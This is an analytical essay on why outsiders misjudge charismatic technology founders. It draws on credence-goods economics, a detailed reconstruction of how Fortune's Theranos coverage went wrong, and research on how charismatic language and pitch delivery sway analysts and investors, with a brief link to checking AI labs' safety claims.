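# Why journalists and analysts misjudge charismatic technology founders, and how outsiders can check AI lab leaders' safety claims

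## What outsiders have to judge, and what they have to go on

Technology founders raise money, win customers and attract press coverage by describing what their companies have built or are about to build. Most people who act on those descriptions are outsiders, meaning reporters, analysts, investors, officials, members of the public and anyone else who must judge a company without a right to see its internal evidence.

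Outsiders have repeatedly vouched for founders whose central claims were false. The best-known recent examples are Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who were both convicted of fraud. Outsiders have also dismissed founders who turned out to be right. AI lab leaders now present a similar problem, because few people outside their companies can examine their claims about dangers and precautions.

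### Reporters, analysts and investors

Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists for *Meet the press* (2022). In a 2018 draft of the paper, as reported in LeCompte's *How Financial Journalists Work*, 94% of the journalists said accuracy was very important in how their employers evaluate them. 81% said the same of timeliness and 79% of exclusive content, but only 43% of the number of readers. So a reporter's standing with editors can suffer from getting a company wrong, but also from publishing an accurate story a week after a competitor.

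When covering a company, 75% of the same journalists said they were very likely to deal with its media relations staff, 63% to use private contacts in its management, and 49% to use the annual or quarterly reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. A start-up that has not sold shares to the public usually files no such reports, which leaves reporters with the people whose job is to present the company well. These figures may make journalists look more careful than they are, because only about one in ten of the 4,590 journalists emailed answered the survey, perhaps the more scrupulous ones.

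Securities analysts forecast companies' earnings and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. Those on the "sell side" work for banks and brokerages, whose clients pay for the research, often by placing trades through them. The bank may also hope to win work from the company being analyzed, such as handling its next share issue. Analysts with bad records lose clients' attention, but an analyst who was wrong along with every competitor has an excuse that one who was wrong alone lacks. Analysts write mainly about listed companies, so a private company can grow very large with little published analysis of it. Reporters also pass on analysts' opinions. According to Talking Biz News, a trade site that covers business journalism, a survey found that sell-side analysts matter most to the reporters who know least about finance.

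Venture investors buy stakes in young private companies, mostly with money from others, such as pension funds and university endowments. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. When choosing companies, the investors put more weight on the management team than on the product or technology, and they also attributed more of a company's eventual success or failure to the team. This may be a sensible way to pick start-ups, whose products often change, but it means that the outsiders with the most money at stake are largely judging people.

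An investor can lose no more than the stake but can make many times that amount. Suppose a fund pays $1 million for shares that will be worth $40 million if a technology works and nothing if it does not. At a 5% chance of success, the shares are worth $2 million on average (0.05 × $40 million), so the purchase makes sense even for someone who is 95% sure that the company will fail. An outsider who took the investment as a sign that the technology works would be far more confident than the investor.

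### Claims that use reveals, and claims that it does not

All these outsiders face information asymmetry, in which one side of a transaction knows more than the other about what is on offer. How much this matters depends on when, if ever, the less informed side finds out. Economists classify goods by this timing, and the classification works just as well for claims.

A buyer can check the quality of some goods before paying. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as the standard example of these "search goods", since a shopper can try on a coat. Wine is an "experience good", whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added "credence goods", whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

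Car repair is the usual example. The engine runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part, or whether the mechanic fitted one at all. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the familiar advice to have the mechanic put the old part in the trunk. This guards against paying for a replacement that never happened, but it guards against an unnecessary replacement only if the owner can tell from the old part whether it was worn out. Organic food is slightly different. The shopper knows what to ask for but cannot taste whether the farmer followed the rules, because the claim is about how the farmer produced the food.

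Experts seem to take advantage of such ignorance, or at least to treat informed people differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of seven major operations.

Dulleck and colleagues used a laboratory market with 936 participants to test whether reputation keeps sellers honest. Some participants played sellers who knew what each customer needed, and others played customers who did not. Making sellers liable for providing a good enough product had a large effect on how well the market worked, but letting customers recognize sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. Customers could not learn how a seller had treated anyone else, so the experiment leaves open whether a vigilant press would do better. Still, a press that cannot see quality either has little to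 pass on. A founder's long list of satisfied customers is weak evidence for credence claims.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, divide the hidden qualities of AI systems further. They use "credence" only for qualities that outsiders can establish by observing a system many times, such as whether it is biased. "Potemkin attributes" are qualities that no amount of outside observation will reveal, such as whether the developer tested the system thoroughly before releasing it. Outsiders with enough patience and money can check credence qualities themselves, but they need someone on the inside to check Potemkin attributes.

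A blood test is a credence good to the patient, who can't feel whether the result is correct. Hillier, Deeks and colleagues (2025), in *Direct-to-consumer self-tests sold in the UK in 2023*, obtained 30 home tests sold in shops around Birmingham, 11 of which use finger-prick blood. The instructions for 19 tests gave an accuracy figure, which was 98% or higher for 10 of them. The researchers asked manufacturers and distributors for the underlying studies but obtained reports covering only 12 tests. Most of their assessments of those reports were "unclear" because the reporting was too poor to tell whether the study was biased.

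But where a claim sits on the scale depends partly on who is trying to check it. Someone with enough samples and access to an established laboratory can check accuracy by running both tests and comparing the results. Hillier and colleagues describe an earlier review that did something similar for 22 rapid covid tests, comparing the sensitivity stated in the instructions with results from independent clinical studies. The instructions overstated sensitivity, the share of infected people whom a test detects, by 12% overall and by as much as 45% for some tests.

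An exchange's solvency is easier to misjudge, because ordinary use falsely reassures customers. A solvent exchange owns at least as much as it owes. Customers who withdraw their money without trouble may take that as proof of solvency, but an insolvent exchange can also pay as long as few people withdraw at once. Customers discover the insolvency during a run, when it is too late to act.

Some cryptocurrency companies have offered "proof of reserves" instead, a report in which an outside firm confirms that the company holds certain assets. The PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), by staff at the US body that oversees auditors, explains why this falls short. The procedures probably leave out what the company owes, and without that a reader can tell little about whether it is solvent. The company may have borrowed the assets just for the report, and it can lend them out the next day. In some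 cases, the company's management chooses which procedures the outside firm performs.

Calling a model "safe" covers several claims, some harder for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can find out whether a public chatbot refuses a particular dangerous request by typing it in, but finding a failure that occurs once in a million conversations takes a great many conversations. Using the product will not show whether the company ran the tests it describes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that readers can rarely establish from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They add that developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, where customers will never encounter them.

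When outsiders cannot tell good from bad, careful developers can also be at a disadvantage. In the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, buyers who cannot recognize a bad car, or "lemon", will pay only an average price for any car, so owners of good cars stop selling. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI, because a careful developer pays for its precautions while a careless one can make similar claims for less.

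People in this position can also trust too little. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose how far to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. They adjusted in the right direction over time, but they still relied on the systems too little when bad ones were rare and too much when bad ones were common. Partial disclosure of quality helped them avoid the bad systems.

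### What counts as a misjudgment

An outsider misjudges a founder by believing something, flattering or hostile, more firmly than the evidence available at the time allowed, even if the belief turns out to be true. Available evidence includes whatever an ordinary request would have produced. Otherwise, outsiders could avoid misjudging anyone by not asking. A refusal to show evidence also counts as evidence, though not strong evidence, because honest companies guard trade secrets too.

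Three invented cases show how the definition works.

A reporter visits a battery start-up and watches one phone charge fully in three minutes. She asks to borrow a battery for testing, and the founder declines. She reports that the company has solved fast charging, and two years later independent laboratories confirm that it had. She still misjudged the company, because one demonstration on the founder's premises, followed by a refusal, justified saying only that it may have solved fast charging. A columnist who called the battery a hoax on the same evidence also misjudged the company, but only the columnist is likely to be told of the mistake.

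An investor is considering a start-up with a new drug. She pays an outside chemist to repeat the key experiment, and it works. She tells her partners that the chance of success is about one in ten, and they invest a small part of the fund. The drug fails in patients and they lose the money, but nobody misjudged anything. Investors who never lost a reasonable bet like this would be turning down many good companies.

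A founder's fraud does not automatically excuse the people who believed it. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether a company has the $200 million in cash it reports might write to the bank and receive a signed confirmation from an employee whom the founder has bribed. If the money doesn't exist, the analyst has believed a falsehood, but he did what a careful person would do. Suppose instead that the founder's finance chief emails him an equally convincing forged letter, and he never contacts the bank. The founder is just as guilty, but this time the analyst has misjudged, because a phone call would have exposed the lie.

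The definition gives no formula for how much belief a body of evidence allows, so careful people will differ. Someone could fairly give the drug one chance in twenty, but not nine in ten. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because warning signs look obvious to anyone who knows how things turned out. The best protection is to go back to what people asked, were told and said they believed before the outcome was known.

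### Five causes, and how they combine

Outsiders misjudge founders for five separate reasons. Secrecy keeps evidence from people who want it. Charisma is a leader's power to win belief through vision and manner, apart from the evidence. Access journalism is reporting that depends on a subject's willingness to talk, which lets the subject reward or punish coverage. Borrowed credentials work through the credential effect, in which a claim gains trust because respected people are attached to it, even if those people haven't examined it. Thin due diligence means that investors check a company's claims too little before committing money.

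Any one of these might do limited damage alone, but each makes the others worse. When a company keeps its evidence secret, outsiders can judge little besides the founder's manner and the names on the board. Secrecy also makes an interview with the founder more valuable, so reporters are more anxious not to lose it. A warm profile helps attract a famous backer. The next investor sees both, assumes somebody has examined the technology, and checks less.

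Economists call the end state an information cascade, in which each person copies earlier choices and ignores private evidence, so that agreement stops carrying information. The survey of financial journalists shows some of the ways this could happen. In LeCompte's figures, 57% were very likely to talk to financial analysts when covering a company, and 59% were very likely to use social media to follow what other journalists were writing. Neither habit is a fault, and an analyst may well know something the reporter doesn't. But if an analyst, two reporters and an investor all praise a founder, and three of them formed their view by listening to the fourth, their praise amounts to one independent opinion.

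## Theranos: questions answered with trade secrecy

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19, and left Stanford to run it. For ten years the company sought little publicity. In September 2013, an opinion writer at the *Wall Street Journal* published an admiring profile, and Theranos announced plans to open blood-testing centers in Walgreens drugstores. Dark Daily (2015), a news site for clinical laboratories, described the press coverage over the next two years as steady and nearly all positive.

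Conventional laboratories usually test several tubes of blood drawn from a vein in the arm. Holmes claimed that Theranos could run the same tests on a few drops from a fingertip, using small analyzers it had designed itself. She also said it would charge no more than half of what Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid for each test.

*Fortune* magazine put Elizabeth Holmes on its cover in June 2014. In *This CEO is out for blood*, Roger Parloff (2014) wrote that Theranos offered more than 200 tests, "all without the need for a syringe", and that it bought no analyzers from other companies. Investors had valued the company at more than $9 billion. Theranos kept how its analyzers worked a trade secret, and Holmes would not even let the magazine photograph them.

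Sixteen months later, John Carreyrou (2015) reported the accounts of four former employees in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*. One of them, a former senior employee, said Theranos was routinely using its own device for only 15 tests in December 2014. It ran about 60 more on ordinary commercial machines, after diluting the tiny samples so there was enough liquid for the machines to use. Laboratory experts told Carreyrou that diluting samples could make errors more likely. For another 130 or so tests, staff drew blood from the arm with a needle and used commercial machines, much as other laboratories do.

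Theranos disputed the figure of 15 but would not give its own, citing trade secrets. A week later, according to Parloff's *How Theranos Misled Me* (2015), it published a 14-page response claiming more than 80 finger-stick tests for December 2014, all but "a few" of them run with proprietary technologies. That total is close to the other side's count of 75 (15 plus 60), and both are far below 200. The two sides probably disagreed about whether testing a diluted drop on another company's machine counted as using Theranos's own technology.

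In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of defrauding individual investors but acquitted her on four counts concerning patients, and the judge later sentenced her to 11 years and 3 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. v. Elizabeth Holmes, et al*). An appeals court upheld the conviction in February 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Elizabeth Holmes’ Fraud Conviction Upheld by Ninth Circuit*, 2025). The prison authorities have approved her move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid (*Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

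### How the error got into *Fortune*

After the exposé, Parloff reviewed his research to find out how he had come to print the false number. He published an account of what he had asked, what Theranos had told him and what he had assumed, which few reporters have done.

Parloff began with the test menu on the company's website, which listed about 100 tests when he started work in March 2014 and 214 when he was ready to publish. He assumed that Theranos had adapted all 214 to its own device. As far as he could tell, the company had not yet disclosed that it used conventional analyzers for any of them. But a menu only shows what customers can order, and a laboratory can lengthen it by buying another machine.

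The company's use of the term "micro-sample" made the assumption seem safer. The website said Theranos could use a finger-stick or collect a "micro-sample" from a vein. In interviews Holmes used the same word for tiny droplets, and she stressed that even when the company drew blood from a vein, it used a smaller needle and took less. Parloff concluded that these small vein samples went into the same special devices, since the devices were meant to read small samples. But "micro-sample" described only the amount of blood, not which machine analyzed it.

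By May 2014 Parloff had also heard about customers who came for a finger-prick and had blood drawn from a vein instead. This should have worried him more than anything else, because a company that could run all its tests on blood from a fingertip would have little need for vein draws. When he asked about it, Holmes said Theranos was growing fast and used vein draws to handle the volume of samples. Parloff couldn't see how that would help with volume, so he suggested explanations himself. Some centers might be running out of collection tubes or chemicals, or the company might not yet have adapted certain tests to its device.

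That last guess was right, judging by what the former employees later told Carreyrou. Holmes replied that it had more to do with how the company configured its analytical systems and their capacity at any given time. When Parloff asked again later, he was told he was getting into trade secrets.

Theranos did show him what looked like validation studies for scores of different tests. Such studies check a new test's results against those of an established method. He admits that he lacked the expertise to judge what he saw. Studies supplied by the company had also won over one of the enthusiasts in his article, an orthopedic surgeon who had first suspected "snake oil".

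Some of this material was also misleading. O'Brien (2021), in *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, reported for CNN that Holmes had sent Parloff reports that carried the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough and appeared to endorse the technology. Theranos had produced the Pfizer report itself, according to testimony covered by Courthouse News, and Pfizer had by then stopped doing business with the company. A journalist with no knowledge of blood chemistry could have asked Pfizer whether it wrote the report.

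Parloff's last regret is that he left the evasive exchanges out of the article. He printed his conclusion that Theranos ran more than 200 tests without a syringe, but not the conversation about needles that cast doubt on it, so readers had no way to notice the problem he had failed to solve.

The *New Yorker* did better six months later, although its profile was also largely favorable. Ken Auletta quoted Holmes's explanation of the technology and called it "comically vague", a passage that caught Carreyrou's attention, according to Fierce Biotech's *Who's (partly) to blame for Theranos' fallout?*. Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri, read the same profile, wrote on his blog that he would be skeptical until Theranos proved its claims, and then called Carreyrou. A later Dark Daily article quotes Carreyrou as "almost 100% sure" that he would have done nothing without Clapper's call. Auletta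 hadn't worked out how the technology worked either, but he published Holmes's explanation, so a pathologist could judge it. Clapper would have learned a good deal more from Parloff's exchange about needles and volume.

Theranos did not ask *Fortune* for a correction. Murray, then the magazine's editor, wrote in *Did Theranos mislead Fortune?* (2015) that the company never complained about the claim of 200 tests. According to O'Brien, Parloff testified that Holmes praised the article "effusively". She also made use of the article, which the head of the DeVos family's investment office attached to an email recommending her to members of the family, who later invested $100 million.

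### The people who doubted early

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford who studies the reliability of research, published a critique in the medical journal *JAMA* in early 2015, months before the exposé. He had searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for work by Theranos and found two unrelated articles co-written by its employees, neither of which gave any insight into the company. Ioannidis called this "stealth research", meaning research a company conducts and promotes without publishing it for other scientists to examine. As Dark Daily quotes him, the practice left "total ambiguity about what evidence can be trusted".

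That May, Eleftherios Diamandis, who ran clinical biochemistry at a Toronto hospital, argued in a laboratory journal that Theranos had exaggerated most of its claims. He wrote that no one could know the quality of its results without independent evaluation.

Specialists had concrete reasons for doubt. Laboratory experts told Carreyrou that blood from a fingertip often mixes with fluid from the surrounding tissue, which can distort some measurements. *A review of microsampling techniques and their social impact* (2019) concluded that running so many tests on so little blood was still unrealistic in 2018. After the collapse, Benjamin Mazer, a pathologist in training at Yale, complained that reporters had rarely consulted his profession. He wrote that coverage might have been "less fawning and more skeptical" if they had, in a post quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Indictment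 of Theranos executives offers lessons for journalists*.

Mazer wrote in 2018, when everyone knew how Theranos had turned out, but Ioannidis, Diamandis and Clapper all went on record before then. None of the three had examined the device, though, and Ioannidis allowed for "possibly brilliant ideas" behind the company's silence. A reporter who had called them would have had good grounds for writing that nobody outside the company had shown the tests to work, but not for calling Theranos a fraud.

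Parloff's article included the complaint about missing publications. But the critic he quoted was a consultant to Quest Diagnostics, a large laboratory company that stood to lose business if Theranos succeeded, so readers could easily attribute the criticism to rivalry. Holmes replied that her tests used the same basic chemistry as everyone else's, so there was no need to publish anything.

Companies that sell analyzers to laboratories must first satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the tests work. Theranos used its analyzers only in its own laboratory, so a gap in US regulation let it start selling tests without that review. It applied for clearance voluntarily, and in July 2015 it announced the first approval, for a herpes test. The approval was real evidence about that test, but much weaker evidence about the company's other tests. The Stanford Daily reports that Theranos's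 lawyers cited its success with the FDA when they tried to persuade Ioannidis to recant or soften his criticism, which he refused to do.

Many highly valued health start-ups had published little or nothing, so Theranos's lack of publications was not unusual. In 2019, Ioannidis and two colleagues counted the papers of 18 health start-ups then valued at $1 billion or more, and of 29 that had once belonged to that group. The current group had published 425 papers, only 34 of them highly cited, and the former group 413, of which 47 were highly cited, according to MedCity News (2019). The current companies averaged about 24 papers each, although a few prolific ones could account for most of the total.

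Some investors thought the study made too much of this. Nina Kjellson of the venture firm Canaan Partners told *Forbes* that publications were only a small part of what keeps private research rigorous, and that demanding more of them would burden start-ups. *Voice is the New Blood*, a 2025 study of how voice-analysis start-ups present themselves, notes that papers take time and money and do not seem to raise a company's valuation. Ioannidis asked only for some connection with the scientific literature, perhaps a single well-documented paper showing that a company had something extraordinary. This seems a fair request for a product that doctors rely on, but a start-up that fails to meet it may just not have had time to publish.

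### What a refusal is worth

Outsiders misjudge a secretive company when they believe its claims as firmly as if they had seen the relevant evidence it withholds. Secrecy does not mislead them if the company makes no claims.

Honest companies keep secrets so that competitors can't copy a chemical recipe or an engineering design, and Holmes told the *New Yorker* that Theranos was protecting itself from competitors while it tried to do something unique. Secrecy can also hide the fact that a claim is false. The two uses look alike from outside, because honest and dishonest companies, and their lawyers, can all claim trade secrecy. A company can also do both at once, hiding a real invention and the fact that it doesn't work very well.

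Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a reporter can still learn from a refusal. In an invented example, 100 start-ups make impressive technical claims, 20 of which are false. A reporter asks each company how its device works. Of the 20 companies with false claims, 90% (18) refuse to answer. Of the other 80, 60% (48) also refuse. So 18 of the 66 companies that refuse are making false claims, and a refusal raises the chance that a company's claim is false from 20% to 27%.

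That is a small change, and a reporter who treated every refusal as a confession would be wrong about 48 honest companies. But the result depends heavily on the question. Suppose the reporter instead asks how many of the tests on the menu the company runs on its own device today. An honest company reveals little by answering, so perhaps only 8 of the 80 honest companies refuse. If 18 of the 20 companies making false claims still refuse, then 18 of the 26 refusing companies, or 69%, are making false claims.

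A reporter learns most from a refusal when an honest company could easily have answered the question. Ten refusals to answer questions about a company's technology may be hardly more informative than one, because a company with a policy of never discussing its technology will refuse them all for the same reason.

A week after citing trade secrets to the *Journal*, Theranos published its own count of finger-stick tests. That weakens any argument that even the number of tests would have helped competitors by showing how far it had got. Theranos's lawyers had also been selective in their answers on the day of the exposé. Heather King, the general counsel, told Parloff flatly that every finger-stick test ran on the company's own system. But when he asked in writing whether staff ever diluted finger-stick samples for use in other companies' machines, she replied only that Theranos did not dilute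 samples "in the way that the Journal described". That afternoon, Parloff (2015) wrote in *Are the Wall Street Journal’s allegations about Theranos true?* that point by point the company's denial said "remarkably little".

When a company won't answer questions, an outsider can look for evidence that the company doesn't control. In November 2014 the radio reporter Jenny Gold spent a morning at the Walgreens in Palo Alto, talking to people who had come for Theranos tests. She wrote in KFF Health News' *Reporter’s Notebook* that none of the patients she talked to could get a finger-prick. One press officer blamed bad luck and timing, and another warned that the company might cancel her interview with Holmes unless she found a patient who was getting one. A Theranos lawyer later assured her that "significantly more than 50 percent" of tests used a finger-prick. Gold couldn't disprove that by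 spending one morning in one store, but she might have been able to with several more visits.

Gold, who had pitched the story as a consumer feature, called some laboratory experts, couldn't establish what was happening, and dropped it. She didn't publish her account until 2018. So by the end of 2014, at least two reporters knew that customers were having blood drawn with needles, and neither had told the public.

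Outsiders could also check Theranos's accuracy. Kwong's *Additional Troubles for Theranos* describes a comparison, published in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in March 2016, which found that Theranos tended to produce more irregular results than two other laboratories. The researchers did not need to know how the device worked. Researchers could have run a similar comparison soon after Theranos opened to the public in late 2013, and a magazine could have paid for a small one.

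### Whether Holmes lied to *Fortune*

In his reconstruction, Parloff wrote that he believed Theranos had intentionally misled him, but that he didn't think Holmes had lied. The exchanges he describes support him. The menu did list 214 tests, "micro-sample" was vague rather than false, and the answer about volume was too muddled to be true or false. When he asked the company in late 2015 to explain the number in his article, it replied that in 2014 it "could perform" more than 200 tests with its own technology, but did not say what it was actually doing for customers.

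The recordings of Parloff's 2014 interviews, which prosecutors played to the jury in November 2021, are much harder to reconcile with his view. Courthouse News reports that Parloff asked Holmes several times whether Theranos used other companies' devices, and that she denied it. In O'Brien's milder account of the same day, Parloff testified only that Holmes did not tell him the company relied on such machines. But Parloff's 2014 article stated as fact that Theranos bought no analyzers from third parties, which is what a reporter would write after hearing a denial. His reconstruction doesn't discuss that sentence.

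In two other recordings, described in Bloomberg's *Holmes jury hears from journalist who vaulted her to fame* (2021), Holmes told the journalist that the devices could run as many as 1,000 different tests and that they were in use in "military-specific applications". Other witnesses put the number of tests at about a dozen, and prosecutors presented the military claim as one of her most brazen lies. Her lawyer suggested that she might have been protecting trade secrets. Secrecy could explain why someone would decline to answer a question, but hardly why she would answer it falsely.

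The jury did not have to decide whether Holmes lied to a reporter, since the charges concerned investors and patients. Judging by the recordings, she probably did, and Parloff was too generous to her in 2015. He may also have been too hard on himself. A reporter can press an evasive source for a plain answer and print the evasion if none comes. But Parloff seems to have asked plainly about other companies' machines and received a false answer, which further pressing would not have corrected. Carreyrou has similarly defended the reporters who praised Theranos, asking how much blame they deserve when their subject was lying to them.

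The journalists who believed Theranos deserve some of the blame. Parloff had heard about the needles, knew that he didn't understand the explanation, and had a pile of studies that a pathologist could have read for him. He believed the claim more firmly than that evidence allowed, whether or not Holmes was lying.

Parloff's editor, Murray, was slower to give up on Holmes. He had visited the company and interviewed her on stage that November. The day after Parloff published his reconstruction, Murray wrote that Theranos had been less than candid about what it could do. He still called Holmes's vision "powerful and sincere", and did not believe she had ever set out to mislead anyone.

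## Charisma and its effect on analysts and investors

Murray's admiration for Holmes's vision outlasted the evidence for her claims. Charisma can have this effect, because it wins belief apart from the evidence.

### Charisma, celebrity and competence

The German sociologist Max Weber brought the word "charisma" from theology into the study of power in the early 20th century. He used it for authority that rests on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary gifts, rather than on custom or legal office. Charisma in this sense depends on the audience as well as the leader. Weber also thought that leaders had to keep proving their charisma. *In Charisma We Trust* (Fanelli, Misangyi and Tosi, 2009) quotes his remark that a leader whose followers don't prosper "obviously is not the god-sent master".

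Rakesh Khurana applied the idea to chief executives in his book *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002). In Fanelli and colleagues' summary, charismatic executives project optimism and confidence to people who already want "vision" and "leadership". Khurana cites an analyst who welcomed Michael Armstrong's appointment at AT&T in 1997 by saying that the company seemed to have found the "superstar CEO" it needed. Armstrong had no results at AT&T to judge yet. Khurana found that boards hired such executives with great enthusiasm that later results did not always justify.

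Celebrity differs from charisma because it depends on a company's past success, which journalists credit to the chief executive. A charismatic newcomer can persuade people to believe in future success without any past success, although the resulting attention may also bring celebrity. Competence is the ability to produce the results. An engineer who has quietly built three profitable factories is competent and may become a celebrity if a magazine notices, but may still lack the charisma to excite investors.

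Outsiders can easily mistake charisma for competence. Fanelli and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Awamleh and Gardner in which people who had heard a strongly visionary speech interpreted the company's performance figures in the speaker's favor. These listeners seem to have inferred success from the speech and paid less attention to the figures.

### New chief executives and their analysts

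Fanelli and colleagues tested whether charismatic language also sways securities analysts. They took a random sample of 800 listed US companies and looked for changes of chief executive between 1990 and 1999. After dropping mergers, bankruptcies, interim appointments and cases without the necessary documents, they had 367 successions. New chief executives suit the question because analysts can't yet credit them with results in the job.

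For each succession, the researchers analyzed the new chief executive's first letter to shareholders. One of them and a student, who worked with neutral labels that gave no hint of the theory, sorted the sentences by topic: the company's past, its plans, or its people and strengths. Software then counted words such as "sluggish" and "disappointing" in the sentences about the past, because, according to the theory, charismatic leaders condemn the status quo. It counted moral and emotional words, such as "believe", "must" and "exciting", in the sentences about plans, and words of fellowship and concern in those about people. A letter's score was the number of these words divided by its length. The average letter had about 1,300 words, of which about 50 counted toward the score.

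This measure is crude. "New", "our" and "we" make up roughly a fifth of the words counted. The fourth most common "negative" word was "gross", which probably often appears in shareholder letters as part of "gross profit". The researchers checked 38 letters by hand and judged only about 5% of the hits to be false, but an uncharismatic executive with a good speechwriter could still score highly. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so they don't account for the effects the study found.

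The table shows those effects for a letter one standard deviation more charismatic than average. The effects are also in standard deviations, which measure how widely a set of values typically spreads.

| What analysts did | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (negative means more favorable) | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Disagreement among analysts (negative means less) | −0.11 | −0.11 |
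| Errors in earnings forecasts (positive means larger) | 0.00 | 0.05 |

All of these except the zero were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but they are small. Analysts rate shares on a five-point scale from "strong buy" to "sell", and the standard deviation of companies' average ratings was 0.64 points. An effect of 0.11 standard deviations is about 0.07 points, equivalent to one analyst in fourteen moving from "hold" to "buy". Charismatic language accounted for 2.3% of the variation in recommendations over six months and 1.1% over a year.

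The effect on agreement among analysts may matter more to investors, who tend to trust a consensus. Charismatic letters went with less disagreement even after Fanelli and colleagues adjusted for the average recommendation, which matters because analysts who all say "strong buy" necessarily agree. Analysts who read the same stirring letter may lean the same way without copying one another, as they would in an information cascade. An investor who counts their opinions as separate checks on the company will still be too confident.

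The evidence that charisma made analysts less accurate is weaker. According to the paper's text, charismatic language explained 17% of the variation in forecast errors over a year, but a standardized effect of 0.05 would ordinarily explain about 0.25% (0.05 squared). The smaller figure is safer to use.

In a more suggestive follow-up analysis, Fanelli and colleagues report that analysts forecast higher earnings after charismatic letters, but actual earnings were no higher. However, the paper describes this relationship as positive while printing the coefficients for those forecasts with minus signs, so either the description or the signs must be wrong. When the researchers divided analysts by past accuracy, charismatic language was associated with larger errors only in the less accurate half, possibly because the better analysts had learned to discount it.

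The study gives reasonable evidence that charismatic letters influence analysts' opinions, though companies with charismatic letters may differ in other ways that analysts like. It gives much less evidence about whether those opinions were wrong, because the researchers did not track whether the shares went on to justify the favorable recommendations.

### One-minute pitches

Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, tracked start-ups from their pitches to their later outcomes. They studied applications to five accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars, which give young start-ups a small investment and a few months of training. Applicants usually recorded a short video and posted it on a public site such as YouTube. Hu and Ma found 1,139 of these videos from 2010 to 2019, with a median length of 68 seconds. Each accelerator offered a fixed sum in any given year, so it decided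 only whether to invest.

The researchers used software to rate how each pitch looked and sounded. One program examined the speakers' faces ten times a second for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Others rated voices for excitement and pleasantness, and counted positive, negative and warm words in the transcript. The researchers then used factor analysis to combine these measures into one score, the "Pitch Factor", weighting them to capture as much of the variation between pitches as possible.

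Hu and Ma describe the score as a pitch's overall positivity, passion and warmth, but in practice it mostly reflects the voice. Its weights, which are similar to correlations, are 0.91 for vocal excitement and 0.88 for vocal pleasantness, but only 0.08 for happy faces and 0.06 for warm words. People seem to judge positivity in much the same way, since those who compared pairs of videos agreed with the software about which was more positive nearly 90% of the time.

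Accelerators accepted 8.5% of the applicants. A pitch one standard deviation more positive was 3 percentage points more likely to be accepted, a 35% increase over that base rate. Accelerators accepted 12.3% of the most positive fifth of pitches, compared with 6.1% of the least positive fifth.

Hu and Ma tried to rule out the possibility that better founders simply sound more enthusiastic. When they adjusted for what founders said, including the novelty of the idea and any discussion of cash flow, the effect barely changed. In an early draft, they also adjusted for founders' education and work experience, which reduced the effect only from 3.0 points to 2.6. They found a similar pattern in applications to a university's start-up program. Investors may still have seen a difference in quality that the researchers couldn't, but it would have to be something other than the obvious credentials.

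Two further results make it harder to believe that investors were just treating enthusiasm as a sign of quality. Teams that used more words about ability were less likely to win funding, by 4 to 5 points per standard deviation. A less positive pitch also lowered the chances of funding by 17 points for all-female teams, but by only 1.8 points for all-male teams. It's hard to see why a flat voice would be about nine times as informative about a woman's company. In mixed teams, the women's delivery made no clear difference.

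### Did warm pitches mislead the investors?

Start-ups with more positive pitches did worse than others the investors backed, which suggests that investors were wrong to favor positivity. In Hu and Ma's early draft, which followed funded start-ups to July 2019, each standard-deviation increase in positivity was associated with a chance of raising more venture capital that was 8.9 percentage points lower (132 companies) and a chance of survival that was 4.3 points lower (174 companies). Hu and Ma later extended the follow-up to 2023, and the published article still reports that these start-ups underperformed.

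They favor the explanation that investors hold founders who pitch warmly to a lower standard, rather than concluding that enthusiasm damages companies. An invented example shows how this would work.

Suppose 100 start-up founders pitch warmly and 100 pitch flatly. In each group, 10 founders have a 50% chance of success, 20 have a 30% chance and the other 70 have almost none. Investors can judge these chances well, but charm makes them lenient. They fund warm founders who have at least a 30% chance, but require at least 50% from flat founders. The first two rows of the table show the result.

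| | Start-ups funded | Average chance of success | Weakest start-up funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bar for warmth: warm pitches | 30 | 37% | 30% |
| Lower bar for warmth: flat pitches | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Same bar for everyone: warm pitches | 40 | 35% | 30% |
| Same bar for everyone: flat pitches | 30 | 43% | 30% |

The funded start-ups with warm founders do worse on average than those with flat founders, even though the two groups of applicants were equally good. Investors have turned away 20 flat founders who were just as promising as 20 of the warm ones they backed.

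But the last two rows show that fair investors can produce the same pattern. Here investors fund any founder with at least a 30% chance of success. Among the warm founders, 10 have a 50% chance and 30 have a 30% chance. Among the flat founders, 20 have a 50% chance and 10 have a 30% chance. Warm founders again win more funding and do worse on average.

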